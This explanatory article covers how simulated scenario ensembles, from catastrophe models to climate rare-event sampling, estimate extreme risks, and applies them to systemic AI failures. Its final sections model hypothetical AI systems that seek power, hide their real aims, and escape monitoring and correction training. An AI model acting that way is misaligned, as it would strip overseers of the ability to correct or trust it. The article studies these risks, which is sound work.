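# Simulated extreme scenarios for testing societal resilience, and the probability of rare systemic AI failures

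## What are scenario ensembles, stress tests and systemic AI failures?

A scenario is one possible course of events, and a scenario ensemble is a large set of them, usually generated by computer. Emergency planners, insurers and bank supervisors build ensembles to study floods, market crashes, reactor accidents and other severe events with little historical data. They want to know how often such an event might happen and what would stop working if it did. Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about AI failures, as hospitals, banks and public offices come to depend on the same AI models.

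The wider aim is societal resilience, a society's capacity to keep essential functions going during a shock and to recover afterwards. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition that also includes resisting a shock beforehand and adapting after it. It finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. A stress test is one way to look for such evidence before a real emergency. It checks whether a system keeps working under a severe scenario, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

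### Reading a 1-in-100-year loss from simulated years

Most ensembles come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a model is run many times with randomly drawn inputs to count how often each outcome occurs. *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam on the idea's origin. In 1946, while playing solitaire as he recovered from an illness, Ulam wondered how often a game of Canfield can be won. He couldn't work out the answer with combinatorics, so he thought of laying out the cards a hundred times and counting the wins.

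Catastrophe models, which insurers use to price the risk of storms and earthquakes, simulate weather and buildings instead of a card game. *Risky business* (Hirji, 2012) describes the steps for hurricanes. Modellers fit probability distributions to the tracks, pressures and wind speeds of past storms, draw thousands of artificial storms from them, and group these into hypothetical years. For each storm, they calculate the wind at every place along its path. They then use a damage curve for each type of building to estimate the damage from that wind, and past insurance claims to help estimate its cost.

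Suppose a modeller has simulated 1,000 years for one stretch of coast, added up each year's losses, and sorted the years from the largest loss to the smallest. The table shows seven of those years, with invented figures.

| Rank | Simulated year | Loss that year ($ million) | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 940 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
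| 2 | 87 | 610 | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 5 | 903 | 390 | 0.5% | 200 years |
| 10 | 341 | 260 | 1% | 100 years |
| 20 | 778 | 170 | 2% | 50 years |
| 50 | 15 | 90 | 5% | 20 years |
| 100 | 466 | 45 | 10% | 10 years |

The 1-in-100-year loss is $260 million, because ten of the thousand simulated years had losses at least that large. The 1% in the table is a tail probability, the chance of an outcome at or beyond a stated extreme level in a stated period. According to the modelling company Verisk, the yearly chance for a given loss is its rank divided by the number of simulated years. The return period is one divided by that chance, so in a catalogue of 10,000 years, the 40th largest loss has a yearly chance of 0.4% and a return period of 250 years. An exceedance curve plots the yearly chance against the size of the loss, and an insurer can use it to find how much money to hold for a year of any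 given rarity. The curve is least reliable for the rarest losses, even if the model is perfect. The 1,000-year figure here comes from a single simulated year, and simulating another thousand years might have produced a very different one.

A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. People misread this return period if they expect such losses at regular intervals, since two can occur within three years. The US Geological Survey (USGS) notes that one rare flood does not make another less likely soon afterwards. The chance of at least one such loss also grows over longer periods. If the years are independent, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, over thirty years and about 63% over a hundred. A researcher quoted in Earth Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* gives nearly the same figure for a century and warns that people confuse it with the 1% yearly chance.

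### From the hydrogen bomb to bank supervision

Ulam's idea was first used in weapons research. *Hitting the Jackpot* (Summerscales, 2023) recounts that John von Neumann set out the first Monte Carlo computation for an electronic machine in a 1947 letter, and that the first runs followed on the ENIAC computer in spring 1948. Nuclear engineers later applied probability to accidents. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, relied on fault trees, diagrams that break a failure into combinations of smaller failures whose probabilities can be combined. In 1987 the economist Karen Clark founded the first catastrophe modelling company, but insurers showed little interest until Hurricane Andrew in 1992. According to Hirji, insurers' own statistical methods had put the maximum insured loss at $6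 billion, Clark's company estimated about $13 billion, and the actual loss was about $16 billion. At least eleven insurers collapsed. Bank supervisors adopted stress tests on a large scale after the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve (2009) and two other agencies examined the 19 largest US bank holding companies to see how much capital each would need if the recession turned out worse than expected.

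### Estimating how likely, and finding out what would break

Planners use ensembles to estimate how likely a loss is and to find out what would fail, and much confusion comes from judging one use by the standards of the other. An insurer setting a premium needs to know the likelihood, so the simulated years must occur in the right proportions. An error in the assumed frequency of strong storms would carry over into the estimate. A hospital planner may only need to know what would fail. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 simulated years end with a region running out of blood for transfusions, and that in 35 of those 40 the same refrigerated depot lost power. That depot is the weak point whether the true frequency of shortages is 0.4% or 4%, though the frequency may well matter to whoever has to decide if a generator is worth its price.

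In *A scoping review and stress testing framework for High Impact Low Probability events*, Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes (2026) make a similar distinction in infrastructure research. They use "risk stress testing" for estimating the likelihood and consequences of predefined hazards, and "resilience stress testing" for examining how well a system keeps functioning under disruption, and how it recovers and adapts. Twelve of the studies they reviewed do not name a specific hazard. An engineer can study the effects of a pumping station failure, for example, without deciding whether a flood or a cyberattack caused it.

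The Reactor Safety Study shows that a list of possible accident sequences can be useful even when the estimates of their likelihood are unreliable. The study reported very low accident probabilities with more confidence than its data justified, and an outside review called some of the calculations "indefensible". The regulator disowned the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the original study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident.

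Bank supervisors test banks against hypothetical scenarios. In the severe case of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, which the Federal Reserve says is not a forecast, share prices fall by about 58% within three quarters, unemployment climbs to 10% and house prices drop by 30%. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion in total, and their highest-quality capital would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% of risk-weighted assets, leaving them able to go on lending. The test estimates how the banks would fare in such a recession, but not when to expect one.

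A search for weak points can fail by leaving out the part that breaks. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, catastrophe modellers, like nearly everyone else, did not expect the levees of New Orleans to fail. Their models left out that possibility, so simulating more storms would not have helped. The same gap may be common in infrastructure planning. Of the 72 studies that Cheshomi and colleagues sorted by sector, 66 covered only one sector, such as water or transport, and so could not show a failure spreading from one sector to another.

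### Systemic AI failure

A systemic AI failure is a failure of AI systems that spreads across institutions because those institutions share systems or depend on one another. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea to finance, where the failure of one local bank in the 1930s could set off runs on others.

A hospital might use an AI model to sort incoming patients while a bank in the same city uses the same company's model to screen payments for fraud, with neither knowing that they share a supplier. If the supplier's servers go down, patients wait longer and payments pile up on the same morning, and the city must handle both problems at once when it had planned only for one or the other.

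On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffered overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, remarked that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, Anthropic to an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI to an outage at its Memphis computing centre, which also affected other companies that rent capacity there. Public information has not confirmed a common cause, and the timing may have been a coincidence. The reports describe users losing access but do not mention problems at hospitals or banks. The outages do show that an institution keeping a second AI provider as a backup could find both unavailable.

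Selling can spread without an outage or a shared supplier. Suppose twenty investment funds use AI trading agents trained on much the same market history. When prices dip, a few agents sell to limit their losses. Their sales push prices lower, which leads the other agents to sell too. Each agent has done what its owner wanted. Hacker and colleagues describe this as herding among models with similar training data or designs, and expect it to amplify price swings when markets are already under stress.

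An error repeated by many agents is harder to notice. Employers, lenders and landlords might each run their own agent, all built on the same model, which misreads a certain kind of foreign employment record. An audit at any one firm would find only a few wrong refusals, which the firm might consider tolerable. An applicant with such a record would be refused everywhere and could not get an independent second opinion, because every agent uses the same model. Hacker and colleagues give biased outputs in hiring, lending and content moderation as their example.

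A single model's mistake is smaller in scale than a systemic failure. A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose may do grave harm, but the harm doesn't spread unless other clinics repeat the error or depend on the first clinic. Deliberate misuse has a different cause. When a criminal gets a model to write malware, the model is doing what the criminal intended. Misuse can also cause a systemic failure, since an attacker who disables a model provider cuts off service to the hospitals and banks that rely on it, just as a broken router would. The cause still matters for estimating probabilities because attackers, unlike broken routers, choose their timing and adapt to defences.

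Many sources group all these risks under one heading. Bengio and colleagues do separate malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but under systemic risks they discuss effects on jobs and human autonomy, which are gradual changes more than failures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. This list combines misuse with malfunction and leaves out an outage at a provider that hospitals and banks depend on. Hacker and colleagues object that EU law ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, when a less capable model can do widespread damage if enough institutions build on it. They seem right about the failures considered here, because an outage is systemic when many institutions depend on the provider,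 however capable the model is. A published probability of "systemic AI risk" may therefore refer mostly to engineered pandemics or rogue systems, and readers cannot apply it to a failure of shared services.

### Frequency, belief and deep uncertainty

Probability figures also differ in their basis. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that scientists estimate flood probabilities from the highest flow measured at a river gauge in each year on record. The result is an observed frequency or an extrapolation from one. No such record can exist for the claim that there is a 2% chance of an AI outage closing emergency departments across a country before 2030, because the years before 2030 will happen only once. That 2% is a degree of belief, and someone who sincerely holds it should regard two cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs.

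If the inputs to a Monte Carlo simulation are an expert's guesses, the output is a degree of belief too, even though it is given to more decimal places. It looks like a frequency because the modeller calculates it by counting simulated years.

People also use "chance" to describe both missing information and inherent randomness. Tony Warnock, in a sidebar to Eckhardt's article, notes that dice and roulette wheels follow Newton's laws and appear random only because nobody knows their exact starting conditions. Radioactive decay, as far as physicists can tell, is inherently random. Most of the uncertainty about AI failures is more like the uncertainty about dice, and a planner could remove some of it. For example, the hospital's and the bank's contracts show whether they use the same provider. A modeller who has not seen the contracts might enter a 30% chance that they do. Running the simulation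 a million times would not make that number more accurate, but phoning the hospital and the bank to ask would.

Deep uncertainty is a worse situation, in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. The example of the trading agents comes close to this. A modeller would have to decide how many funds use similar agents, how quickly those agents act, and what each does when the others sell. Two competent teams could make different choices and get very different tail probabilities, with no past crash of this kind to check them against. Climate scientists often handle such disagreement by comparing many simulations. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), using a definition from the UN climate panel's glossary, says the variation across such an ensemble "may give an estimate of modelling-based uncertainty". The word "may" is needed because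 the simulations can share an untested assumption. If ten teams all assume that traders will switch their agents off in time, their results will agree closely, but that agreement is not evidence that traders would do so.

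## How can a simulation produce extremes that nobody has observed?

A simulation can go beyond the historical record because many extremes are unusual combinations of ordinary events. A record month of rain might need ten Atlantic storms to follow the same track one after another, but none of them has to be remarkable on its own. A model that simulates single storms accurately will produce such a month if it runs for long enough, even if the data behind it contain none. This can take millions of simulated years, and an extreme month may also come from a fault in the model. Statisticians have good methods for reducing the computation needed, but their methods for dealing with model faults are weaker.

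### What plain Monte Carlo costs

Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates the probability that an outcome passes a given level by dividing the number of runs that pass it, called hits, by the total number of runs, n.

If the true probability is p, that estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For rare events, what counts is the size of the error compared with p. An error of one in a million is trivial for a coin toss but enormous for an event whose whole chance is one in a million. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

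relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

For small p, the relative error is nearly one over the square root of the expected number of hits, so a 10% error requires about 100 hits. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. A modeller who stopped after one million runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no hits and reporting a probability of zero.

According to *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025), an accurate estimate needs a simulation at least ten times as long as the event's return period, which is too long to run with a detailed climate model. By the formula above, even a simulation of ten return periods would still leave an error of about 30%.

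### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing rare cases more often than they occur, then weighting them down to recover the true probability:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ hit(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here f is the real probability density of the input, g is the density the modeller draws from, and hit(x) is 1 if the outcome passes the level and 0 otherwise. If a value is a thousand times as common under g as under f, each hit it produces counts as a thousandth of a hit.

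In the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance of a value above 4.75 is 1.02 in a million. A modeller who did not know this could estimate it by drawing from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75. About half the draws would be above 4.75, and each of those would have a weight f(x)/g(x) of e^(11.28 − 4.75x). The table shows six invented draws.

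| Draw | Above 4.75? | Amount added to the sum (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90 | no | 0 |
| 4.80 | yes | 9.9 |
| 5.10 | yes | 2.4 |
| 4.31 | no | 0 |
| 5.60 | yes | 0.2 |
| 4.20 | no | 0 |

The average of the six draws is 2.1 in a million, which is the right order of magnitude. The variance of a single weighted draw is about 5.4 times the square of the true probability, so reducing the relative error to 10% takes 5.4/0.1², or about 540 draws, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

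The saving depends on the choice of g. In theory, a perfect g draws only failures, in their true proportions. Wouters, Schiemann and Shaffrey (2023) point out in *Rare event simulation of extreme European winter rainfall* that constructing it requires knowing the probability the modeller is trying to find. In practice, the modeller therefore has to guess where the failures are.

A wrong guess can go unnoticed. Suppose the system in the example also fails when the value drops below −4.5, which has a chance of 3.4 in a million, so the true probability of failure is 4.4 in a million. If a modeller knows only about the upper failure and keeps drawing around 4.75, each draw has a chance of roughly one in 10²⁰ of landing below −4.5. After 540 draws the estimate will be close to 1.0 in a million, less than a quarter of the true value, and the calculated error will still be about 10%. More draws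 will shrink the calculated error but leave the estimate wrong. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, because the one draw in 10²⁰ would carry a weight of about 150 trillion, but in practice that draw will never occur. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general result for cases with two regions of failure and a sampling distribution that covers only one.

Engineers face this problem when they test self-driving cars, because they have no formula for the situations in which the software fails. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that general-purpose search methods can badly underestimate the risk in such cases while passing the standard diagnostic checks. They instead train a neural network on early runs to draw a boundary around all the failures, then estimate the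 chance of landing inside it. If the network is poor, the boundary is too wide and the estimate too high, which is safer than underestimating the risk. This guarantee holds only if pushing a failing input further in the harmful direction never makes it safe again. That assumption is reasonable for the load on a bridge but less so in traffic, where a pedestrian who would be hit at one walking speed may cross safely at a higher one. Researchers have also applied these estimators to language models, whose possible inputs are even harder to map.

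### Copying the runs that head for the extreme

A weather model has a vast number of variables, and its extremes build up over days or weeks, so writing down a useful g is almost impossible. Splitting, also known as subset simulation or cloning, leaves the model unchanged and copies the runs that are heading for the extreme.

Suppose a reservoir has a one in a million chance of overflowing. The modeller marks six water levels, with overflow as the sixth, spaced so that a run at one level has a one in ten chance of reaching the next. The modeller keeps the runs that reach the lowest mark and replaces the others with copies of them, adding tiny random changes so that the copies diverge. The modeller repeats this at each later mark. The probability of overflow is the product of the six conditional probabilities, 0.1⁶, and each of these takes relatively few runs to estimate. If the stages were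 independent, 5,400 runs at each, or 32,400 in all, would give a 10% error. Copies of one run share a history, so the real error is larger, but the method still needs far fewer runs than direct simulation.

The technique, like Monte Carlo, comes from nuclear physics. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) traces it to work Kahn and Harris published in 1951.

Wouters and colleagues tested a version of this method on European winter rainfall, using a simplified global climate model. They started 250 runs on 1 December and paused them every five days. At each pause they cloned runs with a lot of rain over Europe and ended some of the dry ones. They tracked how much more likely this made each surviving run so that they could correct for it. By the end of February, the surviving runs averaged 220 mm of rain for the winter. Only 13 of 490 winters in an ordinary simulation had more. The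 estimated probabilities agreed with those of the ordinary simulation to within its margin of error.

The experiment used 61 simulated years against 490 for ordinary simulation, but this overstates cloning's advantage because the ordinary simulation also covered every spring, summer and autumn. For equal numbers of winters, cloning made the relative error about 7.5 times smaller in the rarest range examined. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, ordinary simulation would need about 57 times as many to match it. Cloning brought no gain for more common winters, below about 217 mm.

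Choosing the wettest runs works for a whole winter because rain in December counts towards the total, but a cloudburst has no such early rainfall to build on. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024) reports that classical cloning fails for short, sudden events like heavy rainstorms. By the time a run is visibly extreme, its copies have no time to drift apart, so they all produce much the same storm. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* describes a modified method that disturbs the runs some time before they reach the next level.

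Week-long heat waves pose a similar problem, since today's temperature is a poor guide to next week's. When Lancelin and colleagues cloned the runs that were currently hottest, the curve of heat wave intensity flattened out at a return period of about 100 years. The method had missed the ways that more intense heat waves develop, so a planner using the curve would have wrongly concluded that heat waves in France could hardly get any worse. As with the badly placed bell curve, the output showed no sign of the error. They found it only because their climate model was fast enough to run for 50,000 simulated years as a check.

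Lancelin and colleagues solved this by choosing the runs with an AI weather emulator, a neural network that imitates the climate model with a small fraction of the computation. At each pause the emulator forecast how every run would develop, and the algorithm cloned those most likely to produce extreme heat. With 400 runs, this accurately reproduced the 50,000-year reference for both France and the US Midwest. For 10,000-year events the method was mostly more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, although the gain in precision for France peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. The emulator could not replace the climate model, because when they used it alone to simulate heat waves, its return periods were wrong even on a scale of decades. But it could rank the runs well enough for the algorithm to choose which ones to clone.

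### Old forecasts as alternative histories

All these methods find the probability of an event inside a model. Lancelin and colleagues state that they did not examine how well their climate model's rare events match real ones. Climate scientists have studied that question most thoroughly with a method called UNSEEN (UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles).

UNSEEN uses forecasts that weather services have already run. A service runs each seasonal forecast dozens of times from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean, varying the starting conditions slightly each time. The differences grow, and after some weeks each run has its own weather. One run may resemble what actually happened, and the others are seasons that could have happened under the same climate. Pooling the runs over several decades gives a far larger sample than the observations do.

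Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*. In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any other January in over a century of observations, and cleaning up after that winter's floods in the Thames valley cost more than £1 billion. Thompson and colleagues reran the Met Office's forecasting system for the years since 1980 to produce 4,200 simulated Januaries, and several were wetter than January 2014. They estimated a 7% chance that at least one month in any given winter would break the observed record in south-east England, and a 34% chance of a record in at least one of four English regions. December broke its record most often in the simulations, which they take as a sign that south-east England had been lucky with its Decembers. They put the chance of a month as wet as January 2014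 at just over 1% a year.

The larger sample also narrowed the range of plausible estimates. With samples of only 35 years, the length of the observed record, a monthly total of 234 mm could be a 1-in-100-year event. In the full ensemble, only two cases exceeded that level, a chance of about 0.05%. The government's National Flood Resilience Review also used the method, according to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*.

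Jain, Scaife and colleagues (2020), in *Current chance of unprecedented monsoon rainfall over India using dynamical ensemble simulations*, applied UNSEEN to several forecasting models at once. According to Hermanson's Met Office presentation *UNSEEN* (2020), they tested eight models against observed rainfall from 1901 to 2013 and kept the five that passed, which together produced 1,669 simulated summers. The worst drought on record, in 1972, had a rainfall deficit of about 23%, and the chance of a larger one is 1.6% a year. The wettest summer, in 1988, had an excess of about 16%, and the chance of exceeding it is 2.6% a year. A deficit of 30%, far beyond anything observed, could occur about once in two centuries.

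If summers wetter than 1988 have a 2.6% chance of occurring each year, the 113-year record should contain about three, but it contains none. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. India may have avoided such summers by chance, or the models may produce them a little too often. Simulating more summers would not show which explanation is correct.

### Independence, stability and fidelity

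Scientists check an ensemble of this kind in three ways before trusting it. *An open workflow to gain insights about low-likelihood high-impact weather events* (Kelder, Marjoribanks and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure and applies it to three extremes from 2020.

Independence means that the runs are really different histories. If they still resemble each other because they started from the same weather, 10,000 simulated years may contain far less information than they seem to. For N runs with an average correlation of r, the effective number is

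N* = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

By this formula, even weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of runs. In their study of spring heat in Siberia, Kelder and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 among the runs with the shortest lead time, but kept them to preserve the sample size. Twenty-five runs with that correlation are equivalent to only about four independent runs.

Stability means that the model's climate does not drift as a forecast runs on. In August forecasts for California and Mexico, the runs with the longest lead time were too cold, so those runs were removed.

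Fidelity means that the simulated weather is statistically like the real weather. The test draws 10,000 artificial records from the ensemble, each as long as the real one, and calculates the mean, spread, lopsidedness and tail weight of each. The simulation passes if the real record falls within the middle 95% of the artificial ones on all four measures. February rainfall averaged over the whole UK failed because the simulated totals varied too little from year to year. Shifting the average could not fix that, so the case was dropped. Thompson and colleagues had used the same test, and their model passed in four of six regions. It failed in the two western ones, probably because its 60 km grid is too coarse to show how hills intensify rain.

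Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a few decades of observations describe the ordinary range of the weather fairly well but the 1-in-1,000-year event hardly at all. Models that give quite different probabilities for extreme events can therefore all pass. In *A Multi-model Likelihood Analysis of Unprecedented Extreme Rainfall* (2024), Irving, Risbey and colleagues compared ten sets of forecasts for the two weeks of rain that flooded Australia's east coast in 2022. They excluded the models that failed basic fidelity tests, but the remaining estimates of the return period still ranged from 320 to 1,814 years. A standard statistical analysis of the observations gave 297 years.

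Researchers disagree about whether UNSEEN reduces uncertainty. Mele and Ruggieri (2024), in *Advances in understanding extreme meteorological events*, a review of the method, count lower uncertainty among its main advantages over using observations alone. Irving, Stellema and Risbey (2026) dispute this in *Quantifying the uncertainty associated with extreme weather likelihood estimates*. They used several models to study extreme heat and rain across Australia, and added up the uncertainty from three sources. Disagreement between models made up 60–70% of the total and bias correction another 30–40%, while the statistical error that large ensembles are meant to reduce was trivial. At most locations, the total was at least as large as the uncertainty of an estimate from observations. Their evidence is stronger, because a study that uses only one model cannot measure disagreement between models,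 the largest source of uncertainty. Thompson and colleagues had themselves warned that results from a single model might be overconfident.

Even a large ensemble may contain no event as extreme as one already observed. *Assessing the UNSEEN Flood-Relevant Winter Extreme Precipitation Over the Island of Ireland* (Bile, Murphy and Thorne, 2026) compared two modelling systems. Both passed the fidelity test, one after bias correction. In the preliminary results, the heaviest simulated single day of rain was 18% above the observed record in one system and 3% above in the other. But the highest simulated 30-day total was about 9% below the record in one and 18% below in the other.

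### Making a known storm worse

Ensemble boosting starts from an event that is already extreme. Scientists go back to several days before a severe storm, change the conditions very slightly, and rerun the model many times to see how much worse the storm could have been. PreventionWeb's *Exploring just how extreme future storms could get* describes a study by Gessner and colleagues of heavy rain and snow in central Europe between October and April. They made tiny changes to the humidity, and the reruns indicated that storms in the near future could bring 30–40% more precipitation than past ones. The researchers could not rule out even higher amounts.

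Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for small changes to a weather model's starting conditions that would produce a chosen disaster. Their algorithm runs the model, measures how far the result is from that disaster, calculates which changes would bring it closer, and repeats. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes to the starting conditions, the simulated Fiona instead followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

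A storm made this way comes with no estimate of its probability, because the algorithm searched for it. Planners can still use the altered Fiona to stress-test a flood barrier or run an emergency exercise. Boosting by random changes is closer to splitting, and Lancelin and colleagues note that recent work has extended it to estimate probabilities by treating it as single-step splitting.

### Known physics, long records and AI in society

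Weather models can credibly simulate weather more extreme than any on record because the equations for the movement of air, water and heat still hold in a storm that nobody has seen. Scientists can also use decades of measurements to reject models that get ordinary weather wrong.

The first of these applies less clearly to AI emulators, because they learn from past weather without solving the equations. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, used one to generate 10,560 years of weather for the United States. It produced heavier daily rain than any in the 83 years of reconstructed weather they compared it with, and they could estimate 1-in-100,000-year rainfall with a statistical error that was mostly below 15%. That figure assumes the emulator is realistic, which they did not investigate in depth. They write that for the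 most extreme events such a check is "by definition difficult or impossible".

Tests on real storms are more encouraging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three leading AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones to address the worry that such models depend on conditions well represented in their training data. Both operational models improved on a leading conventional forecast, and by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. But forecasting a storm a few days ahead is easier than correctly estimating how often unseen storms would occur.

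Modellers of AI in society have only a partial equivalent of the physics used to simulate the atmosphere. Engineers know which services stop when a data centre loses power, how long a hospital's generator lasts, and how quickly payments pile up behind a failed server. Testers can also copy an AI model and run it thousands of times, which they can't do with the atmosphere. But no equation describes how nurses, traders and ministers react when several systems fail at once, and their reactions largely determine whether the failure spreads.

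Records of AI failures are even thinner. Outages such as those of 3 September 2026 leave public traces, and providers keep logs, so a modeller can measure how often a single service goes down and check a simulation's rate of ordinary outages against that. But the failures that matter here spread through hospitals, banks and public offices at once, and there is no long record of them, so a modeller has almost no data for testing how often a simulation produces them. Any record would also go out of date quickly. Thompson and colleagues could treat 35 winters as samples of one climate, but AI companies replace their models within months, and an incident from two years ago may involve a system that few institutions still use.

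## How are scenarios of AI failure modelled when there is no precedent?

Because there is no record of systemic AI failures, modellers have tried four other approaches. They borrow data from systems that resemble AI, split the event into steps that experts can judge one at a time, build causal models that combine expert judgement with test results, or write detailed scenarios and ask insurers to price them. All four methods produce numbers, and in several published cases readers can use simple arithmetic to check how far those numbers follow from the assumptions.

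### Borrowing data from similar systems

Until data on AI exist, modellers can use a lookalike distribution, which is a probability distribution measured on something similar to AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes two ways to build one. A modeller can take failure data from conventional warehouse robots and add a small chance of an extreme failure to represent faults peculiar to AI. Or the modeller can assume at first that the AI system performs exactly like the process it replaces, and refit the distribution as real data come in.

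Perrier tries the idea on an invented company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Without AI, picking takes 10 units of time on average. With AI it takes 8, except in 2% of cases, where the time comes from a heavy-tailed distribution that allows very long delays. Perrier models forecasting and delivery similarly. He links the stages first with a copula, a formula that makes bad results at one stage tend to occur with bad results at another, and then with a Markov chain, in which the company moves between states such as "operational" and "major failure" with set probabilities. Higher figures in the table are worse.

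| Method | Stages using AI | Average outcome | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Picking | 10.86 | 44.82 |
| Copula | All three | 11.83 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Picking | 40.36 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | All three | 43.94 | 210.77 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average but makes the tail heavier. However, AI lowers the average only in the copula results and raises it in the Markov chain results. Both methods model the same imaginary company, so the disagreement comes entirely from modelling choices.

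The heavier tail comes from Perrier's assumptions, including an unmeasured 2% chance of an extreme failure in picking. If delivery has the same 2% chance, at least one of the two fails badly on about 4% of days. The last column averages the worst 5% of days, so it depends mostly on how bad Perrier assumed a rare failure would be.

Some of the assumptions also produce unrealistic results. The AI forecaster's rare "extreme" errors average 3.74, while its everyday errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the average extreme error is smaller than a typical everyday one. The copula total also seems to add forecast errors with their signs, since the baseline average of 12.97 is close to the sum of the averages for forecasting (0), picking (10) and delivery (3). A forecast error of −20 would then cancel 20 units of delay, although a real company would lose money on that error.

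A company with good logs could replace the invented numbers with measured ones and keep the most useful part of the method, the comparison between running with AI and without it. Estimating a 2% daily chance of failure to within 10% would take about 100 failures, or 5,000 days (about 14 years), and the company would replace its software many times in that period. A rough estimate would take a year or two.

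Models of failures that spread between institutions depend heavily on the choice of analogy. Past outages at cloud companies are a fair guide to an AI provider going down. Data on warehouse robots are of little use for modelling thousands of AI agents making the same mistake on the same day, because robots mostly break down one at a time.

### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Experts who cannot estimate the probability of a whole catastrophe may be able to estimate the probability of each condition it requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examines the risk that AI systems pursuing power will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

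| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting but flawed ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
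| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The table makes it easy to see where two people disagree. For example, a reader who thinks the third premise is 80% likely and accepts the other probabilities gets an overall estimate of 10%. But the table covers only one route to disaster, so it leaves out catastrophes that AI might cause in other ways.

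In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Froolow objected that a single number for each premise hides how unsure people are. He replaced each number with the spread of answers from a survey of people who follow the subject, then ran Carlsmith's chain of premises as a Monte Carlo simulation. In most runs, at least one premise had a low probability and the total risk was small, but in a minority of runs the total risk was very high. His preferred summary figure was below 2%.

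Suppose, as a smaller example, that a catastrophe needs two premises to be true, and that each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The probability of catastrophe is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with each case equally likely. It is below 10% in three of the four cases, but the average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%, and an insurer would have to charge for that average. Froolow's method shows that most of the risk may lie in a minority of possible worlds, which matters if research could reveal whether the real world is one of them, but it does not remove the average risk.

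A risk assessment published as a preprint in June 2026 uses many more inputs and reports far less uncertainty. Its fault tree has six routes to a loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070, including deception, power-seeking and deliberate misuse. An event tree then follows that loss of control through the safeguards that might still contain it to six possible consequences, ranging from infrastructure collapse to human extinction.

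Each route's probability is the probability that the threat arises multiplied by the probability that each safeguard fails. For an AI system that hides its real aims, the preprint's most likely values are 20% for the threat, 60% for the failure of training meant to make the system accept correction, 50% for the failure of monitoring, and 45% for the failure of alignment techniques, which are meant to give the system the right aims from the start. The product is 2.7%. The probabilities of the six routes add up to 12.4%. The preprint's simulation draws every input at random from a range around its most likely value. Across 1,000 runs, the median total is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

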